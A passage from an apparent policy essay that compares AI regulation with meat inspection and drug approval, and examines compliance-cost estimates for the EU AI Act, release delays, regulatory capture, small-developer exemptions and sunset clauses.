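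AI is further behind on inspection. A slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present, while no American law requires inspectors inside AI companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would come closest. Inspectors also need the skills to challenge a plan. The Government Accountability Office found in *Better USDA Oversight and Enforcement of Safety Rules Needed* (2002) that meat inspectors were not consistently identifying and recording plants' violations four years after HACCP began. The USDA had started sending better-trained officers to review the plans, but expected to take several years to review them all. An AI model could be obsolete by then, although an AI regulator would have only about a dozen developers to review.

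The European Commission's power to take a model off the market is AI law's closest equivalent to the power to close a meat plant. The Supreme Beef case shows that courts may not uphold such a power if the law doesn't clearly state which results justify using it.

Governments have the expertise to judge a developer's plan, but often not in the offices that enforce the law. The UK's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI have staff who can design a difficult test and recognise a poor one, but neither can penalise a developer for failing a test. California's attorney general can seek a fine but has no comparable testing staff. The Department of Agriculture could correct the beef plants in 2002 because the agency that ran the laboratory tests also enforced the rule.

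## What mandated process costs, and who pays

A process mandate requires staff and auditors, and it can also delay useful models, discourage new companies from starting, and keep people working on requirements that no longer matter. For the largest developers, compliance work is probably the smallest of these burdens. Published estimates for AI cover little else, and most of them are forecasts made before the laws applied.

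### The bill for compliance work

The longest argument about cost is over the EU's AI Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the theoretical maximum cost at about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, started from the same assessment and estimated a cost of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years.

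In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the Brussels research institute that had led the underlying cost study, disputed a think tank's €31 billion estimate of compliance costs. The think tank had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had meant the 17% only for high-risk systems, which it took to be a tenth of the total, and only for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Applying it to a tenth of the spending would cut the estimate to about €3 billion, and accounting for companies' existing practices would reduce it further.

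The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it makes its products. CEPS estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The set-up cost alone is 19 to 33 times the Commission's maximum, which excludes the cost of these systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. Established manufacturers may already have one, but a start-up would probably have to pay for most of it.

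Later figures still leave the cost of compliance uncertain. When the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, its staff conceded in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that there were "no reliable calculations" of what compliance cost businesses, since most of the Act didn't apply yet. An industry-side article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a German AI Association study that put the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification.

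The European Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, a duty that has little to do with testing frontier models. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, €5 billion by 2029, but it covers a package of digital laws.

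Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. The Commission expected about 1,250 mid-sized companies to save €2,000 each. It started with 38,000 such companies and an AI adoption rate of 41%, then assumed that a third of the adopters develop AI and that the rules affect a tenth of those. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies, so the Commission seems to have left out the 41%. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided".

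Only a few estimates concern frontier developers. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on advanced models and expected them to take 5,000 hours a year across the industry. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. But the department had expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and if there were only five, each would need 1,000 hours. Industry groups said the total was far too low. Rinehart also used three AI models to estimate the burden and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. These figures are guesses as well.

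The most detailed figures for testing come from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models. It assumes that a company would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and new documentation and quality systems. The estimated cost is about €824,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34% of the investment in the model, and about €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07%.

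These figures are old, the final law differs from the draft, and tests have become more expensive since 2023. But even if the true cost for the larger model were ten times as high, it would be only about 0.7% of the roughly €2 billion investment.

### The same bill for a start-up and a leading developer

The Future Society estimates that the larger model takes 33 times the investment of the smaller one but less than twice the compliance cost. Because the cost of compliance barely depends on size, it burdens small companies most. Suppose a start-up and a leading developer, with sizes invented for this example, each face a bill of €800,000 and need five people for three months, or 1.25 years of staff time.

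| | Start-up | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | €8 million | €8 billion |
| Compliance bill as a share of spending | 10% | 0.01% |
| Staff | 40 | 4,000 |
| Compliance work as a share of staff time | 3% | 0.03% |

The leading developer would have to pay €800 million to bear the same financial burden. The start-up also can't easily spare the five people, who may be the only ones able to do the tests.

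A company that spends €8 million a year could not train a frontier model, so current frontier laws wouldn't impose this cost on it. Brookings, an American think tank, estimates that California's SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies. The example shows what smaller developers could face if a legislature extended the same duties to them unchanged.

It also leaves out the cost of acting on what the tests find. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, for example, must have cost far more than any report. If a mandate leads to safeguards like that, the compliance estimates miss most of both the expense and the benefit.

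### Waiting alone and waiting together

When only one developer delays a release, it loses sales, but its customers lose little because they can use a rival's product immediately. In the earlier worked example, the careful developer lost 3 in sales to a fast rival this way. If a law makes both developers wait, neither loses sales to the other, but customers can't get a new model from either. A common rule therefore shifts much of the burden of delay from the careful developer to the public.

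*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes how the voluntary 30-day review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could affect businesses that build products on frontier models. These businesses would mostly be waiting together, so the delay wouldn't change which of them was ahead. But a company chosen as a "trusted partner" could get a model before its competitors. A business that needed a bug fixed might also have to wait another month for the fix, and a small one might have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround.

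Nobody has measured what users lose by waiting, but the loss depends on how large the benefits of frontier models are, how fast those benefits grow, and how long releases are delayed. Suppose the yearly benefit doubles every year. If every release comes 30 days late, users at any given time have the benefits they would otherwise have had 30 days earlier, which are about 5.5% smaller. With a 90-day delay, they lose about 16%. If the benefit would have been $100 billion this year, the 30-day delay costs users $5.5 billion. To be worth that, the extra review would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster this year by 0.55 percentage points, or prevent $5.5 billion of smaller harms.

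The answer changes a great deal if the benefits grow more slowly or if a law adds little to the time developers already spend on review.

### What the 1962 drug law delayed

The classic evidence that review can deprive the public of useful products comes from American medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The same law stopped companies from selling a drug simply because the FDA hadn't objected in time.

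The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He estimated that consumers saved some money by not buying drugs that didn't work, but lost more from the drugs they never got. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser drug rules. He found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this the "drug lag". Regulators had more reason to fear approving a drug too early than too late, because everyone could see the victims of a bad drug, while patients who might have benefited from a missing one usually never knew it.

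The law didn't cause the whole decline. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American rules cut it roughly in half.

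Some of the missing drugs were also no loss to patients. When the FDA re-examined 3,443 products approved before 1962, it eventually judged about 1,050 ineffective. Britain also had the heart drug practolol, which damaged some patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Drug approval is a better guide to what happens when regulators can block a release than when they only require a review process. FDA officials could hold up a drug without losing any sales. Under a process mandate, the developer decides when to release the model and loses money by waiting, so it is less likely to be too cautious. Drug trials also took years, while the AI proposals involve delays of weeks or months, and people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one.

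### The apps that never appeared

The best-known evidence on how regulation affects the entry of new products comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

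The apps that left had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The loss of new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will be popular. When fewer apps are released, fewer become hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as entry overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that the lower entry would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

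Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no good control group, because the GDPR affected developers around the world. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from developers in six other countries. They attribute the exits elsewhere to the law's reach beyond Europe, but we would expect the same pattern if Google had caused the exits.

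Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that apps probably left Google's store because Google removed them, not because of the GDPR. In December 2017, Google announced newer technical requirements for apps, and it then removed many outdated ones. More than half a million apps were gone by the end of April 2018, before the GDPR took effect, and the total in Apple's store barely changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues had found that apps collecting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this finding fits either explanation.

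The evidence on entry is stronger. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The estimate of lost value is much less certain, because it assumes that the GDPR caused the fall in entry and that the market would settle at the lower level.

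Apps are a poor guide to frontier models. One person can make an app cheaply, so a few thousand euros in legal fees may decide whether it is worth launching. A company that wants to build frontier models needs hundreds of millions for computing power, and The Future Society's estimates are small by comparison. The GDPR also covered small developers and made it harder to earn money from advertising, whereas frontier laws mostly exempt small companies and don't restrict how a developer makes money. The study would be more relevant if lawmakers extended process mandates to the thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models.

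### Rules that suit the companies they cover

Regulatory capture occurs when a law or regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose that each year a useless rule costs an established company €10 million but stops a newcomer from taking €50 million of its profits. The company gains €40 million from the rule, while the public gets less competition and no added safety.

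Large AI developers have plenty of opportunity to shape the rules, because they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. If a regulator copied their methods into a standard, they would already be running the required tests, while a newcomer might have to buy them even if it had a cheaper way to find the same danger.

So far, though, the visible changes to frontier AI bills have mostly weakened them. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law doesn't. A later Assembly analysis mentions changes made to address opponents' concerns, though this doesn't prove that developers got the audits removed. Negotiations that the industry influenced also weakened New York's RAISE Act. This looks more like an attempt to avoid strict rules than to keep newcomers out.

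Weakening a law doesn't necessarily help small companies. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that where foreign technology companies dominate a market, looser rules may entrench them further. A start-up gains little when a duty that never applied to it is relaxed, and it may lose customers if, without a law, they trust only the best-known developers to be careful.

### Exemptions for small developers

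The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) that neither California's law nor New York's bill covers small developers.

Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as training grows more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. The new model would be just as capable and perhaps just as dangerous, but it would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶. It would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but within a few more months developers could train an equally capable model that didn't.

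A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models that cross it, even if those models are far behind the frontier. These companies would face duties designed for the most dangerous models of an earlier year.

A revenue threshold like California's protects small companies from this, but it also exempts a well-funded newcomer that hasn't started selling anything, so someone has to keep revising the thresholds. California relies on recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's rule-writing office should be faster, but every revision gives companies near the threshold a reason to lobby.

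### Templates and mutual recognition

Shared templates and standards can make compliance cheaper for covered companies. In a 2025 Commission survey, 20% of those who answered the question thought their costs under the high-risk rules would be at least 80% higher without common standards or similar tools. The survey had 44 respondents, but the percentages imply that at most 30 answered this question, so the 20% represents no more than six companies.

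Standards help only if they arrive in time, and the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Templates save companies money, but they also make symbolic compliance easier, because a company can fill in a form in an afternoon without learning anything about its model. They are safer for facts that every company should report in the same way, such as how long testers had access, than for the analysis of what could go wrong.

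Under mutual recognition, a company that complied in one jurisdiction would count as compliant in another. Business groups have asked for more of this between EU laws. It looks feasible between the EU and American states, since CSIS finds that their frontier AI rules share core priorities. OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU.

If jurisdictions had to accept each other's rules in full, developers might choose the one with the least demanding rules. New York, for example, would lose its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents if it had to accept California's rules. Governments could avoid this by recognising each other's test results and documents while keeping their own deadlines and penalties. Companies wouldn't have to repeat tests, which probably cost more than filling in another form, but they would still have to know several laws.

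### Rules that outlive their use

A requirement can keep costing money after it stops being useful, for example when testers must keep running a test that new models recognise. Nobody has published a measurement of this cost in frontier AI.

Legislatures can be slow to review the processes they mandate. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, five years after it entered into force, when the models its drafters knew will be long obsolete. Europe's attempt to simplify the Act earlier has satisfied few people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 are more cosmetic than real. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry complains that the EU's wider deregulation drive is too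 slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces an earlier decision on whether to keep the law. But it can remove useful rules along with useless ones, especially if the legislature is deadlocked when the date arrives. Companies may also put off investing in compliance if they expect the law to lapse. Consumer groups raised a similar objection when the EU considered delaying its rules for high-risk AI.

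Regulators might do better to put expiry dates on individual tests and keep the general duty to look for risks permanent. A regulator could drop a test after two years unless there was evidence that it still found problems or deterred developers from causing them. Developers would need to record what each test found and how much staff time it took so that the regulator could judge this. These records would also replace some of the guesses about cost with figures.
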